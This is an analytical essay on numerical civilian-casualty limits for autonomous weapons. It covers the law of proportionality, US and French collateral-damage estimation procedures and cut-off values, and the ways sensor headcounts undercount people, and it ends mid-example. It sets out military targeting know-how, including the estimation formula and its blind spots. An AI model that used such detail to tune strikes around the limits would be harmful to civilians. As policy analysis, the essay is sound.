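# Counting people near a target: civilian casualty limits in autonomous weapons and who should set them

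## The law of proportionality and the idea of a programmed casualty limit

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A programmed casualty limit is one way to restrain such a weapon near civilians. In the simplest version, the weapon finds a lawful target, such as an artillery piece at the edge of a village, and its sensors count the people within a set distance of the target. If this headcount is above a number N that someone fixed before the mission, the weapon holds fire. Otherwise it attacks.

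The law of war sets no numerical limit on civilian harm. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and applying that rule takes much more than a count. A programmed limit, N, is appealing because a computer can easily compare two numbers, and a commander can read the rule, argue about N and change it.

### Which weapons the proposal concerns

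The definition above is close to that of the US Department of Defense, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the model of the standard view. Government experts negotiating in Geneva agreed on similar wording in 2026, though only for weapons able to kill. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon takes the last step in an attack. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone may be thousands of kilometres away, and software may do most of the flying, but the drone is not autonomous in this sense because the pilot picks the target and releases the missile. A program that recommends targets or estimates civilian deaths for an officer who then decides is not autonomous either. A weapon that attacks by itself while an operator watches, ready to override it, is autonomous because it needs no further input to strike.

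Lundgren and Wood point out that this definition of autonomous weapons includes missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines, and they think it is too broad for most debates. The breadth matters little for casualty limits, because the proposal concerns only autonomous weapons with sensors good enough to count people, which excludes landmines. A person using a piloted drone or an advisory program sees the number and can disregard it, but on an autonomous weapon the comparison with N determines whether the attack goes ahead, unless an operator steps in.

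### The rule and its wording

States first wrote proportionality into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule appears three times, in nearly the same words, in the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage which "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one of that kind. Under Article 57(2)(b), the duty continues after the decision, and the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive.

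The rule also applies to states that have not joined the treaty. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a Chatham House study, treats the Protocol's wording as customary law that binds every party to a conflict, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

Proportionality is easy to confuse with two related rules, distinction and precautions. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. In its casebook on the law of war, the ICRC considers whether the target is lawful before it considers incidental harm to civilians. The order matters for a headcount because even a low count does not make a civilian a lawful target. In its simplest form, the proposal begins with a weapon that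 has already found a lawful target, so it assumes that someone has solved the problem of distinction.

Even judges have conflated proportionality with the ban on attacks that have no military objective. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, the court considered the shelling of a football match attended by about 200 people, including soldiers, and found that anyone would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Gillard objects that the same court found no clear sign that the attackers knew soldiers were there. An attack with no military objective is already unlawful, so there was no military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm.

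Precautions raise a different problem. Suppose N is five, three people stand near the gun, and the weapon carries two warheads, either of which would destroy the gun. The duty to minimise harm requires using the smaller warhead if feasible, but a casualty limit permits either, since three is below five.

### Expected, advantage, excessive

Because proportionality concerns "expected" harm, it covers the harm that a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen from the information reasonably available. An attacker who knows more than that must use the extra knowledge. The harm need not be certain, or even likely. On Gillard's reading, likelihood affects only how much weight a harm receives, with less probable harms counting for less.

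A raw headcount leaves likelihood out altogether. A better measure is the number of expected casualties, which is the sum of each nearby person's probability of being killed or injured:

expected casualties = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A limit of five people near a target could block a strike with fewer expected casualties and allow one with more. Suppose one strike has ten people at the edge of the blast, each with a one-in-ten chance of being hit, and another has two people beside the target, each with a nine-in-ten chance. The limit would block the first strike, with 1.0 expected casualties, and allow the second, with 1.8.

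The "concrete and direct military advantage" is defined more narrowly than the harm. The gain must be military, which excludes political benefits, economic benefits and the weakening of civilian morale. It must result from the attack itself, and speculative gains don't count. Yet the gain may depend on events far from the target. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little unless other strikes destroy the rest, in which case the attacker must weigh the advantage and harm of all the strikes together. One of Gillard's examples is the Allied diversion of 1944, when attacks around the Pas de Calais drew German attention away from Normandy. Nobody looking only at the Pas de Calais could have judged the value of those attacks. An autonomous weapon circling over a single gun is similarly unable to assess the advantage of destroying it, unless someone has supplied information about how the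 gun fits into the operation.

The word "excessive" is hard to interpret. The ICRC's first draft of the rule used "proportionate", which some states would not accept, and neither the Protocol nor the military manuals explain the replacement. Gillard argues that nothing indicates the imbalance has to be large. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires "clearly excessive" harm, but only to convict a person of a war crime, and the rule that binds armed forces is stricter. Manuals give extreme examples, such as that bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city centre would be excessive, while striking an ammunition depot next to a farmer ploughing his field would not. Between these extremes, commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement, provided that they gather the information they should and act in good faith.

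The usual standard for reviewing a commander's judgement afterwards comes from the 2003 Galić trial judgment (*Case No. IT-98-29-T*) of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges imagined "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made sensible use of the facts at hand. If that person could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties, the attack was disproportionate. Lawyers now usually speak of the reasonable commander instead of a reasonably well-informed person. A 2000 report to the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had already used the phrase "reasonable military commander".

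Under this standard, a strike's lawfulness depends on what could reasonably have been foreseen beforehand, not on how many people it killed. An attack can therefore breach the rule even if by luck it kills no one, and can comply despite many deaths if they were not reasonably foreseeable. The standard also assumes a person in the attacker's circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, that is presumably whoever planned or ordered its use, judged on what they knew or should have known at the time, which may be hours before the weapon counts anyone.

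### What a headcount leaves out

Put together, the test has three steps:

1. Estimate the civilian harm.
2. Estimate the military advantage.
3. Judge whether the harm is excessive to the advantage.

Gillard sets out a similar sequence and warns that its formulaic look misleads, since nobody can quantify either side with mathematical precision.

A headcount supplies only part of the harm estimate. It includes everyone near the target, whereas the proportionality rule concerns civilians, so enemy soldiers standing nearby inflate the figure. That error at least favours restraint, and the Protocol itself requires an attacker to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. The headcount's omissions are more serious because they understate the harm. Damage to homes, clinics and waterworks also belongs in the estimate, as does indirect harm, because the treaty's word "direct" qualifies the advantage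 and not the harm. If a strike on a power station stops the water purification plants and people then fall ill, the attacker must include the illness, provided that it was reasonably foreseeable. If nobody is within a kilometre of that power station at three in the morning, the strike satisfies even a limit of N = 0, although the expected harm may still be enormous.

A programmed casualty limit takes no account of military advantage, so it treats two strikes with the same headcount alike, whether the target is a sentry or the headquarters directing an offensive. The law can treat them differently. In a hypothetical example from 2005, the Israeli High Court said that soldiers may shoot at a sniper firing from his porch even if a neighbour or passer-by is harmed, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents. In 2010 the German Federal Prosecutor declined to prosecute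 over an airstrike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. He reasoned that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate, given the threat from the fuel and the presence of a senior Taliban commander.

In these cases, lawyers reached opposite answers about harm to dozens of people because the targets differed. A single N could match the law only if every target the weapon might meet offered about the same military advantage. The cases do not set fixed limits for particular kinds of target, however. The Israeli example was hypothetical, the German one concerned criminal guilt, which has a higher threshold, and Gillard finds little guidance in such decisions about what "excessive" means.

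A better estimate of the harm would not replace the commander's judgement. Several armed forces already have elaborate methods for predicting civilian harm before a strike, but Gillard writes that these methods do not address whether the harm would be excessive. That remains a value judgement, which no "mechanical formula" can produce.

### When the facts change after launch

The headcount is most naturally used to meet the duty to cancel an attack. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of war, stresses that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. A weapon that counts until the last moment could do this well. If two people stood near the gun at launch and twelve are there now, the weapon can break off the attack, possibly faster than a pilot could.

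Among human crews, the duty covers everyone able to stop the attack, whatever their rank, but it arises only when the breach becomes "apparent", which Gillard calls a high threshold. Crews often do not know what advantage their superiors expect. They must report new facts that worry them but fall short of that threshold, so that someone with more information can reconsider the attack. A weapon with nobody to report to can only apply its programmed limit.

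A programmed limit responds only to changes in the number of civilians. Suppose planners accept a risk to four civilians because an enemy commander is in the building, and the commander then drives away. The headcount has hardly changed, but most of the military advantage is gone, so harm that was acceptable ten minutes earlier may now be excessive. If the building no longer serves any military purpose, it is no longer a lawful target. A pilot who saw the car leave would have a reason to stop, but a program that only compares the headcount with the limit would not detect the change.

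### A bar and a permission

The limit described so far, "hold fire above N", could be either of two rules. Used as a bar, it forbids the weapon to fire above N but leaves open whether a strike at or below N is proportionate. Used as a permission, it also treats a count at or below N as sufficient ground to strike.

Armed forces have long set limits on strikes that might harm civilians. In 2010 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan ordered commanders approving an airstrike to confirm first that no civilians were present, and forbade the strike if they could not assess the risk. This policy excluded some attacks that the law would have allowed. Other limits, such as the cut-off value in US practice, determine which level of command must approve a strike. Gillard is firm that such approval cannot make a disproportionate attack lawful, and the same must be true of meeting a numerical limit that a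 weapon checks for itself.

The two uses also fail differently. If a bar is set too low, the attacker loses targets but breaks no law, since the Protocol does not oblige anyone to attack. Setting it too high makes it useless but does no harm, provided that a proper judgement follows. A permission has no later judgement to correct it, so if N is too high for the target, civilians die in an unlawful strike.

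On a weapon that acts alone, a simple casualty limit works as a permission, because every strike it doesn't stop goes ahead without further judgement. It can work as a bar only if someone judges proportionality separately. For example, a commander might decide before launch that harm to as many as N people would not be excessive for this gun, in this place and during these hours. N would then reflect the commander's view of the gun's value as well as the number of people near it, and would be valid only while the facts behind that view held.

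## Casualty estimates and cut-off values in US and allied practice

Military staffs already do by hand much of what a programmed casualty limit would automate. Before a planned airstrike, US analysts estimate how many civilians it may kill or injure. Until 2018, US doctrine had them compare the estimate with a preset number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), to determine who could approve the strike. Lower-level commanders could approve a strike if the estimate was at or below the NCV. Strikes above it needed a higher commander's approval.

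The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Instruction 3160.01B, 2015) sets out the procedure in detail. The Pentagon initially restricted the text but has since put it online. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, describes the next edition, 3160.01C, as classified, so the steps below are from the 2015 edition and may differ from current ones.

### Four levels without a headcount

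Every weapon in the procedure has a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which its fragments, blast or debris pose too great a risk to civilians. Engineers derive it from weapons tests and computer models, and add a margin for inaccurate aim. An analyst draws a circle of this radius around the target and looks inside it for civilian buildings, gathering places and other protected objects. If there are none, the analyst rates the strike "low" and stops. Otherwise the analyst rates it "high" and moves to the next level, which usually has a smaller circle and tighter restrictions on the weapon.

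Level 1 uses a single circle large enough to cover almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. The analyst first confirms that the target has been positively identified and that the rules of engagement, higher command's orders on when and how to use force, permit an attack. Without both, the process stops. The analyst also asks whether civilians use the target, such as a power station that supplies both a town and an army base, and whether hitting it could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood. A target with civilian users always needs a full casualty estimate. If the analyst has no image of the site less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the added risk.

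At Level 2 the analyst considers only precision-guided weapons, without yet choosing a warhead. At Level 3 the analyst takes into account the particular warhead, its fuze and the aircraft or gun that delivers it. A delayed fuze, for example, shrinks the circle because the bomb buries itself before exploding and the ground absorbs most of the fragments. At Level 4 the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors. A bomb must normally explode underground or inside the target, and the main remaining danger is that the blast brings neighbouring buildings down on the people in them. The analyst therefore identifies how those buildings are constructed and looks up a radius for each type.

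At Levels 1 to 3, the edge of the circle is the distance at which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, it is the distance at which blast does less than 1 per cent structural damage. Both standards limit the danger at a given spot, regardless of how many people are there. Suppose forty people are in a market just outside the Level 3 circle, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious wound. The expected number of serious wounds is two, yet the strike rates "low" and nobody estimates casualties. The real risk would often be smaller, because the engineers round the radii up and assume the least accurate guidance system.

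### The casualty formula

Analysts first produce a number of people at Level 5, which they reach when they cannot clear the circle by other means or when the type of target demands it. For each building or outdoor area inside the circle they calculate:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the floor area of all storeys, multiplied by the share of the building that lies inside the circle. Analysts take the population density, the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet, from a regional table. The table has separate entries for places such as schools, hospitals and blocks of flats, by day, by night and during events such as religious holidays. If someone has watched the site or has better intelligence, analysts use that information instead. The casualty factor, the share of those people likely to become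 casualties, is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for outdoor areas and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the radius, and usually 0.25 for buildings that reach only the outer half.

The analyst then adds up the results, includes any civilians the enemy is using as human shields against their will, and rounds up to a whole number. Specialist agencies supply separate figures for toxic releases and floods.

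A hypothetical block of flats has 4,000 square feet of floor space, half of it within the outer part of the circle. With invented densities of five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is 2 × 5 × 0.25 = 2.5 at night, which rounds up to three, and 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 by day. If the cut-off value is one, the analyst rates the strike "low" with the restriction "day attack only". If the aim point then moves a few metres, so that a corner of the building falls within the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0. Even if the affected area stays the same, the estimates become ten and four, both above the cut-off value.

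The result is a rough estimate of expected casualties. Area times density gives the likely number of people present, and the casualty factor approximates each person's probability of harm. The calculation does not require anyone to have seen people near the target. A weapon that counts people with its own sensors would replace the table-based estimate of how many are present with a count that has its own errors, but it would still need something like the casualty factor to convert that count into expected casualties.

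### What the method cannot predict

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders not to treat the figures as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It does not account for pedestrians and passing cars whose presence nobody could predict, or for secondary explosions, such as those of a hidden arms store. The method requires no estimate for tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon. When time is short, aircrew or the controllers directing them from the ground can make a quicker "field" estimate, with a greater risk of error.

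The Joint Chiefs state in a footnote that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets. The casualty estimate mainly covers people around the target, because the method counts a building's occupants only if civilians are known to use the building or the enemy is holding them there. If a family's house is misidentified as a target, an analyst can therefore follow every step correctly and still rate the strike "low".

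A US strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 illustrates two of these limits. According to Defense Daily, the target was a pair of snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed them but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, so they were missing from the estimate and a casualty limit could not protect them. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known.

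### How the cut-off value worked

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the cut-off value as the casualty threshold above which a regional command must send a target to the defence secretary or the president, unless either has delegated the decision. The secretary or the president could set the value for each operation in the rules of engagement. If neither gave guidance, the regional commander could set it.

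Military practitioners writing in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, give an example from lower down the chain of command. If a strike may kill two civilians, and that harm would not be excessive, the rules might require a one-star general to approve it instead of a lower-ranking targeting team. They say staff use the estimate both to judge whether the attack would be disproportionate and to find the right approver. When the cut-off value is used this way, a more senior person can still approve a strike above it, and someone must still judge a strike below it. The Joint Chiefs also say that the estimation method should not be the sole reason for holding up fire on a lawful target.

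The paperwork makes the separation less clear. The last of the procedure's five questions covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether to refer the decision upward. The chapter on Level 5 repeats this question but omits the part about excess. It restates the proportionality rule nearby, but the worksheet has no line for military advantage, and the final step is to compare the estimate with the cut-off value. An estimate equal to that value rates "low", which means that the method "supports engagement" under the stated restrictions, and a hurried officer could easily mistake that for permission.

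The United States has also used casualty limits to prohibit strikes. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones would not kill or injure civilians. The policy did not allow a strike that failed this test, whatever its military advantage, at least without high-level approval.

### Values in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the cut-off values to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. Gersten, who was then running the operations cell for Predator drones, told Defense Daily that a Predator had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, in Kandahar with four people around him. A lawyer at Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for the region, ruled out the strike because nobody could prove who the four were, and Omar drove away. Several months later,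 Gersten says, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the value was six and four people were present, a commander could strike and the lawyers would have to stand down.

On Gersten's account, the number served as a permission from the start. He says the four were bodyguards, in which case there may have been no civilian harm to weigh. If they were civilians, someone still had to judge whether killing Omar justified their deaths. It may well have, but a value of six would have ended the argument without anyone deciding that or whether the four were civilians at all. Gersten is one participant and has a low opinion of the lawyers' role, and Defense Daily cites no document from the conference.

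| Operation | Reported value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily's history of the value, which cites no order |
| Afghanistan | No figure | Neither Defense Daily nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff give one |
| Campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, until the end of 2016 | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily, with comments from Gersten and another retired officer |
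| Exceptions in the same campaign, 2015–16 | About 14 or 15, on request | Gersten's recollection |

These are weak sources for such consequential numbers. The Iraq figure also predates the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which was in use by 2011. Comparison is even harder because the 2015 procedure counts injured people as casualties, while Defense Daily describes the value as a limit on people killed. For Afghanistan, the public record gives restrictions in words rather than numbers. General Stanley McChrystal's directive of July 2009 allowed airstrikes on residential compounds only under prescribed conditions, but the Just Security practitioners note that those conditions are classified.

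Gersten also says that the value depended on the target. It would be 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Such a scale includes a rough judgement of military advantage, but it does not reflect how much a particular commander matters on a particular day.

Officers could also request permission to exceed the value. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a value of 15, and says that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". His account doesn't show whether he asked only when the case was strong or the review had become a formality. Either way, the system depended on being able to reach a senior commander, and an autonomous weapon out of contact with its commanders could not get that approval.

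The Just Security practitioners caution that these procedures come mainly from counter-insurgency campaigns. They expect many of the procedures to be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength, although the legal duties would still apply, because the fighting would be larger and faster and the enemy would degrade the information planners rely on.

### Removal from doctrine in 2018

The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the Pentagon "did not find them to be either effective or useful", and it listed their removal among the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. Howard gave no figures, and when Defense Daily asked about the software that produces casualty estimates, he said it was generally impractical to compile statistics on how well a particular tool reduces civilian casualties. If so, it is hard to see how the Pentagon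 established that cut-off values were ineffective.

The change may have been smaller than it sounds. According to the Just Security practitioners, doctrine no longer uses the term, but the rules of engagement still tie the authority to approve a strike to a level of tolerance for civilian casualties. On their account, commanders lost a standard label and a fixed place for the number in the procedure, but much of its function remains.

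Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, also thought the value served little purpose, but his reason was that the estimates it limited were unreliable. He said the military did not check predicted deaths against actual ones, and that his own team in 2003 had relied on old census figures. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disputed Howard's claim that statistics were impractical. He considered them necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

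Reliable statistics would be hard to collect. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022), a RAND Corporation study that Congress required and Lewis co-wrote, found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly after strikes on buildings. It cites a Joint Staff review in which outside sources had reported 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. Estimates by non-governmental organisations were often far higher than the military's. Planners who tested their predictions against an incomplete count might conclude that they had been too cautious and accept more risk to civilians next time.

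Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued for keeping a cut-off value "or something like that", because it forces planners entering a new conflict to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, claimed there was strong evidence that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians, and cited parts of the battle of Mosul as a warning of what happens without checks. The claim is plausible, but Defense Daily reports no figures behind it, and commanders may receive higher values when the fighting is heavier. Showing that the value itself saved lives would require comparing similar operations under different limits.

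David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, opposed the zero standard used against Islamic State. He argued that it went far beyond what the law required, prolonged the campaign and gave the enemy more time to commit atrocities. This is a serious objection to a limit of zero, since delay can lead to civilian deaths that no estimate for a single strike includes, but it is weaker against having any limit, especially one that a senior commander can waive.

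While the Pentagon was drafting a new instruction on civilian harm under Defence Secretary Austin, Defense Daily reported that the choice between restoring the cut-off value and adopting a non-numerical measure was still open. Garlasco favoured a broader cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and amends, which he said had already replaced the cut-off value. Such a programme could improve casualty estimates over time, but it would not by itself determine whether an officer can approve a particular strike or must refer it to someone more senior.

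### The French alternative

France uses nearly the same method as the United States, but without a public cut-off value. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), has the same five levels as the US procedure, and CICDE calls the two fully interoperable. They have small differences, such as the French check on the target's size at Level 2, which the United States dropped from its own procedure in 2015.

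The larger difference is that the French system assigns each of its five levels to a different level of command, so strikes at higher levels need approval from someone more senior. A French strike may therefore need a more senior officer's approval simply because only a particular warhead and fuze can keep civilians safe, before anyone has estimated casualties. In the US procedure, the need for more senior approval depends mostly on the casualty estimate at Level 5.

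The French Defence Staff also sets the probability of death or injury that civilians near a target may face. It might choose 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and it can vary the figure between theatres. This limit stays the same from Level 1 to Level 4, while the restrictions on weapons tighten. At Level 5 the limit no longer holds, and whoever authorises the strike must understand that it will cause civilian harm. CICDE insists that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits fire. French rules of engagement may contain casualty numbers too, but the published doctrine has none.

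A weapon could apply a French-style limit by holding fire whenever anyone nearby faced more than, say, a 1 per cent risk. That would protect each individual better than a headcount does. But if a thousand people each faced a risk of just under 1 per cent, the expected casualties would still be almost ten, so the rule would also need a limit on total expected casualties.

### Whether the number becomes a licence

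Critics regard the cut-off value as a licence to kill civilians up to that number, and some media and human rights organisations have called it a war crime. Graham (2018) rejects that charge in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*. He argues that it fails on the mental element, the state of mind required for a conviction under the statute of the International Criminal Court. But he adds the condition that commanders must apply the value "neither presumptively nor conclusively" and take constant care to assess proportionality so as to spare civilians.

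Graham's condition rightly rules out applying the cut-off value conclusively, which would treat any strike below it as lawful, or presumptively, which would assume such a strike is lawful until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. But his defence is narrower than it may appear, because a commander could lack the guilty mind that the court requires and still have launched an unlawful attack.

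The evidence on whether commanders met the condition is anecdotal. The Just Security practitioners describe a separate judgement of proportionality, whereas Gersten describes a number meant to silence the lawyers. Both accounts may be accurate for different headquarters at different times. Even the weaker, presumptive use is more dangerous in an autonomous weapon, because nobody is there to notice a reason to set the presumption aside.

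The estimation method doesn't help a commander make the judgement that Graham requires. Wright (2012) makes this complaint in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, drawing on his experience as a US Army lawyer in Iraq in 2007 and 2008. Before he deployed, he asked a panel of experts whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely "unreasonable". In Iraq he found that US practice relied almost exclusively on the rules of engagement, and that trainers rarely told legal advisers to begin with the law itself. He considers the five levels useful for estimating harm, but they don't help decide whether that harm is excessive. The 2015 edition includes that question but still gives no way to answer it.

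Wright proposes a standard that combines the commander's own assessment with the objective test of what a reasonable commander would have decided. He places it within a seven-step targeting procedure, intended for any state or armed group, that applies treaty and customary law before the rules of engagement. Such a procedure could make commanders explain why they expect a certain advantage and why it justifies the harm, which a casualty worksheet does not require. But Wright concludes that nobody can define excessiveness, so two conscientious commanders could follow all seven steps and still disagree about the same strike.

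## How people near a target are counted, and how the count goes wrong

A weapon that applies a casualty limit could take its headcount from the population tables US analysts use, earlier surveillance of the site, software that finds people in aerial images, or indirect evidence such as mobile phone data. Each source misses some of the people who are there.

### Four sources of a count

The average in a population table includes people indoors, whom a camera cannot show. But it describes peacetime conditions, and in war it can be too high or too low. Half the residents of a block may have fled, while three displaced families may have moved into one of its flats.

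Analysts can correct the table by watching a site for hours or days and recording who comes and goes. Armed forces call this record a pattern of life, and analysts use it to estimate how many people are inside at a given hour. If seven people walked into a house and two left, five are probably still there, even if none of them is visible. The method misses anyone who was inside before the watching began or who used a back door, and the information goes out of date. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, compare live video of an insurgent commander entering a building with an informant's report, several days old, that he would be there. The video gives much more certainty about whether the commander is there, and also about whether his neighbours are.

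Two main kinds of software count people in aerial images. A detector draws a box around each shape it classifies as a person, gives the box a confidence score, and counts the boxes that score above a threshold. A density estimator, which is more useful for crowds where bodies overlap, assigns a fraction of a person to each small patch of the image and adds up the fractions. Both kinds miss people who are indoors, under trees or inside vehicles, and both can mistake a post or a shadow for a person. Lowering a detector's threshold finds more of the real people but also produces more false detections. For a casualty limit, the extra false detections are usually worth accepting, because calling off a strike by mistake is less serious than risking the death of someone the software missed.

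Phone network records show roughly how many phones are connected in an area, and analysts compare that number with the one from before the fighting to estimate how much of the population remains. The Israeli military reportedly made estimates of this kind in Gaza. The method can count people indoors, but it misses young children and anyone whose phone is dead, and a power cut can be mistaken for an evacuation. It also gives only an average for a district, which doesn't show whether a particular house is empty.

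Combining sources helps only if they fail for different reasons. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that under Denmark's military manual, the intelligence behind a target should include several types of information, preferably independent ones. An ordinary camera and a thermal camera on the same drone both miss people under a concrete roof, so they are not independent in that case. A camera and a population table are closer to independent. A weapon designed to be cautious could add the people it detects outdoors to the number the table gives for the buildings.

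### People detected, people present and civilians present

Suppose the software detects four people near a gun but misses two more under an awning. Three of the six are the gun's crew, and the other three are civilians. The proportionality rule concerns the three civilians, but the camera supplies only the number detected, which is four.

Better sensors can bring the number of people detected closer to the number present, but counting the civilians among them also requires a judgement about each person's legal status. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, finds that government experts negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva have used the word "identify" in at least five senses. In the weakest, it means that sensors have picked something out from the background, and in the sense that now dominates, that the thing matches a stored profile. A box labelled "person" is an identification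 only in these two senses. Lawyers also use the word for the conclusion that a person or object is a lawful target.

Some targets make the last step fairly easy. Sari discusses the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. It finds a radar by its emissions, which are also what make the object a hostile radar. A weapon that recognises vehicles from images relies on learned visual features that only correlate with the legal category, so its reliability depends on how strong that correlation is. Civilians have no defining feature comparable to a radar's emissions. The law defines them as people who are not combatants, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting can be attacked while doing so.

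Subtracting fighters from the count can introduce errors because fighters can be hard to recognise. Schmitt and Schauss, who both taught at the US Naval War College, describe an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp who may belong to the group or may carry a weapon because the area is lawless. Someone digging beside a road may or may not be planting a bomb. Suppose six people are near a target, the casualty limit is four, and the software classifies two as fighters because they are holding long objects. The civilian count falls to four, so the weapon is allowed to fire. If the two are civilians holding shovels, the attack endangers six civilians, two more than the limit allows, even though the software detected everyone.

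Counting everyone as a civilian avoids this error, but then a limit of four would rule out attacking any gun with a crew of five. Armed forces would therefore have a strong reason to let the software subtract fighters from the count. Subtracting a number fixed in advance, such as the known crew size, would be less risky, but the count would be too low whenever some of the crew were away and civilians were in the image instead.

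All these numbers also change over time. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers almost 30 metres in twenty seconds, so someone outside the circle when the weapon counts may be inside it when the warhead explodes. Sari points out that a weapon that attacks some time after detecting its target must keep tracking it to ensure that it strikes the object it identified. To apply a casualty limit, the weapon would have to track bystanders as well.

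### What a published error rate measures

Researchers usually score counting software by its mean absolute error, the average gap between the software's count and the true count over a set of test images:

mean absolute error = (|c₁ − t₁| + |c₂ − t₂| + … + |cₘ − tₘ|) ÷ m

Here c is the software's count for an image, t is the true count, and m is the number of images. The measure treats overcounts and undercounts alike. Counting 303 people in a square that holds 300 is an error of three, and so is counting nobody in a yard that holds three people. A weapon with a limit of two would correctly hold fire over the square but wrongly fire on the yard.

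Recall, the share of people in the images that the software finds, is a more informative figure for detectors. Precision is the share of the software's detections that really are people. The most important figure for a commander is how often the count is at or below the limit when the true number is above it. Neither recall nor precision gives this figure, which depends on the limit, how many people are usually near such targets, and whether the software tends to miss people one at a time or in groups.

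Recall also depends heavily on the conditions. Doubling a camera's altitude leaves a quarter as many pixels on each person, unless the camera zooms in. At night an ordinary camera may record almost nothing. A thermal camera works better, but it loses contrast when the ground is about as warm as a human body. In a crowd, a detector may count two people standing close together as one, because it discards overlapping boxes to avoid counting one person twice. Trees, walls and vehicles hide people completely or leave only an arm or a head in view. An average over a test set can conceal a very poor result in one of these conditions, so a commander would need the figures for the altitude, light and density of people expected on the mission.

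Even those figures would not transfer directly to war. Public test sets consist largely of peacetime scenes, such as streets, parks and car parks, where people are mostly upright and not hiding. In a war zone there may be smoke and rubble, people may be lying flat, and civilians who hear a drone tend to take cover. The people who prepare the test images also generally mark only those they can see, so the "true" count leaves out anyone under a roof, and a program could score perfectly while missing a family indoors. The published error measures the gap between people detected and people visible, and the number of people present may be much larger.

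### Six people and a limit of four

Small detection errors can matter a good deal near the limit. In this illustrative example, with invented numbers, six people are near the target, the software detects each of them with probability 0.8, and the detections are independent of one another. The rule permits fire at a count of four or fewer. The weapon correctly holds fire only if it detects five or six people:

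- P(six detected) = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262
- P(five detected) = 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.393
- P(four or fewer detected) ≈ 1 − 0.262 − 0.393 ≈ 0.34

With a recall of 80 per cent, the weapon fires about 34 per cent of the time even though the six people present exceed the limit. Missing two of them is enough to bring its count within the limit.

If the misses were independent, a simple remedy would be for the weapon to take three separate looks and use the highest count. The chance that all three counts were four or fewer would be 0.34³, or about 4 per cent. Larger groups would be safer still, since with twenty people present, the chance of detecting four or fewer would be about one in 70 million.

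Assuming that people are missed independently of each other is optimistic, because people near each other tend to be hidden together. If two of the six are under a roof, the count can never exceed four, and the weapon fires every time, however well its software detects people in the open. Looking again from above does not help, and a larger group is no safer if the whole group is under the roof. Suppose twenty people move together and spend a fifth of their time under cover. Each of them is still visible 80 per cent of the time, as in the independent case, but the chance of a count of four or fewer is 20 per cent instead of one in 70 million.

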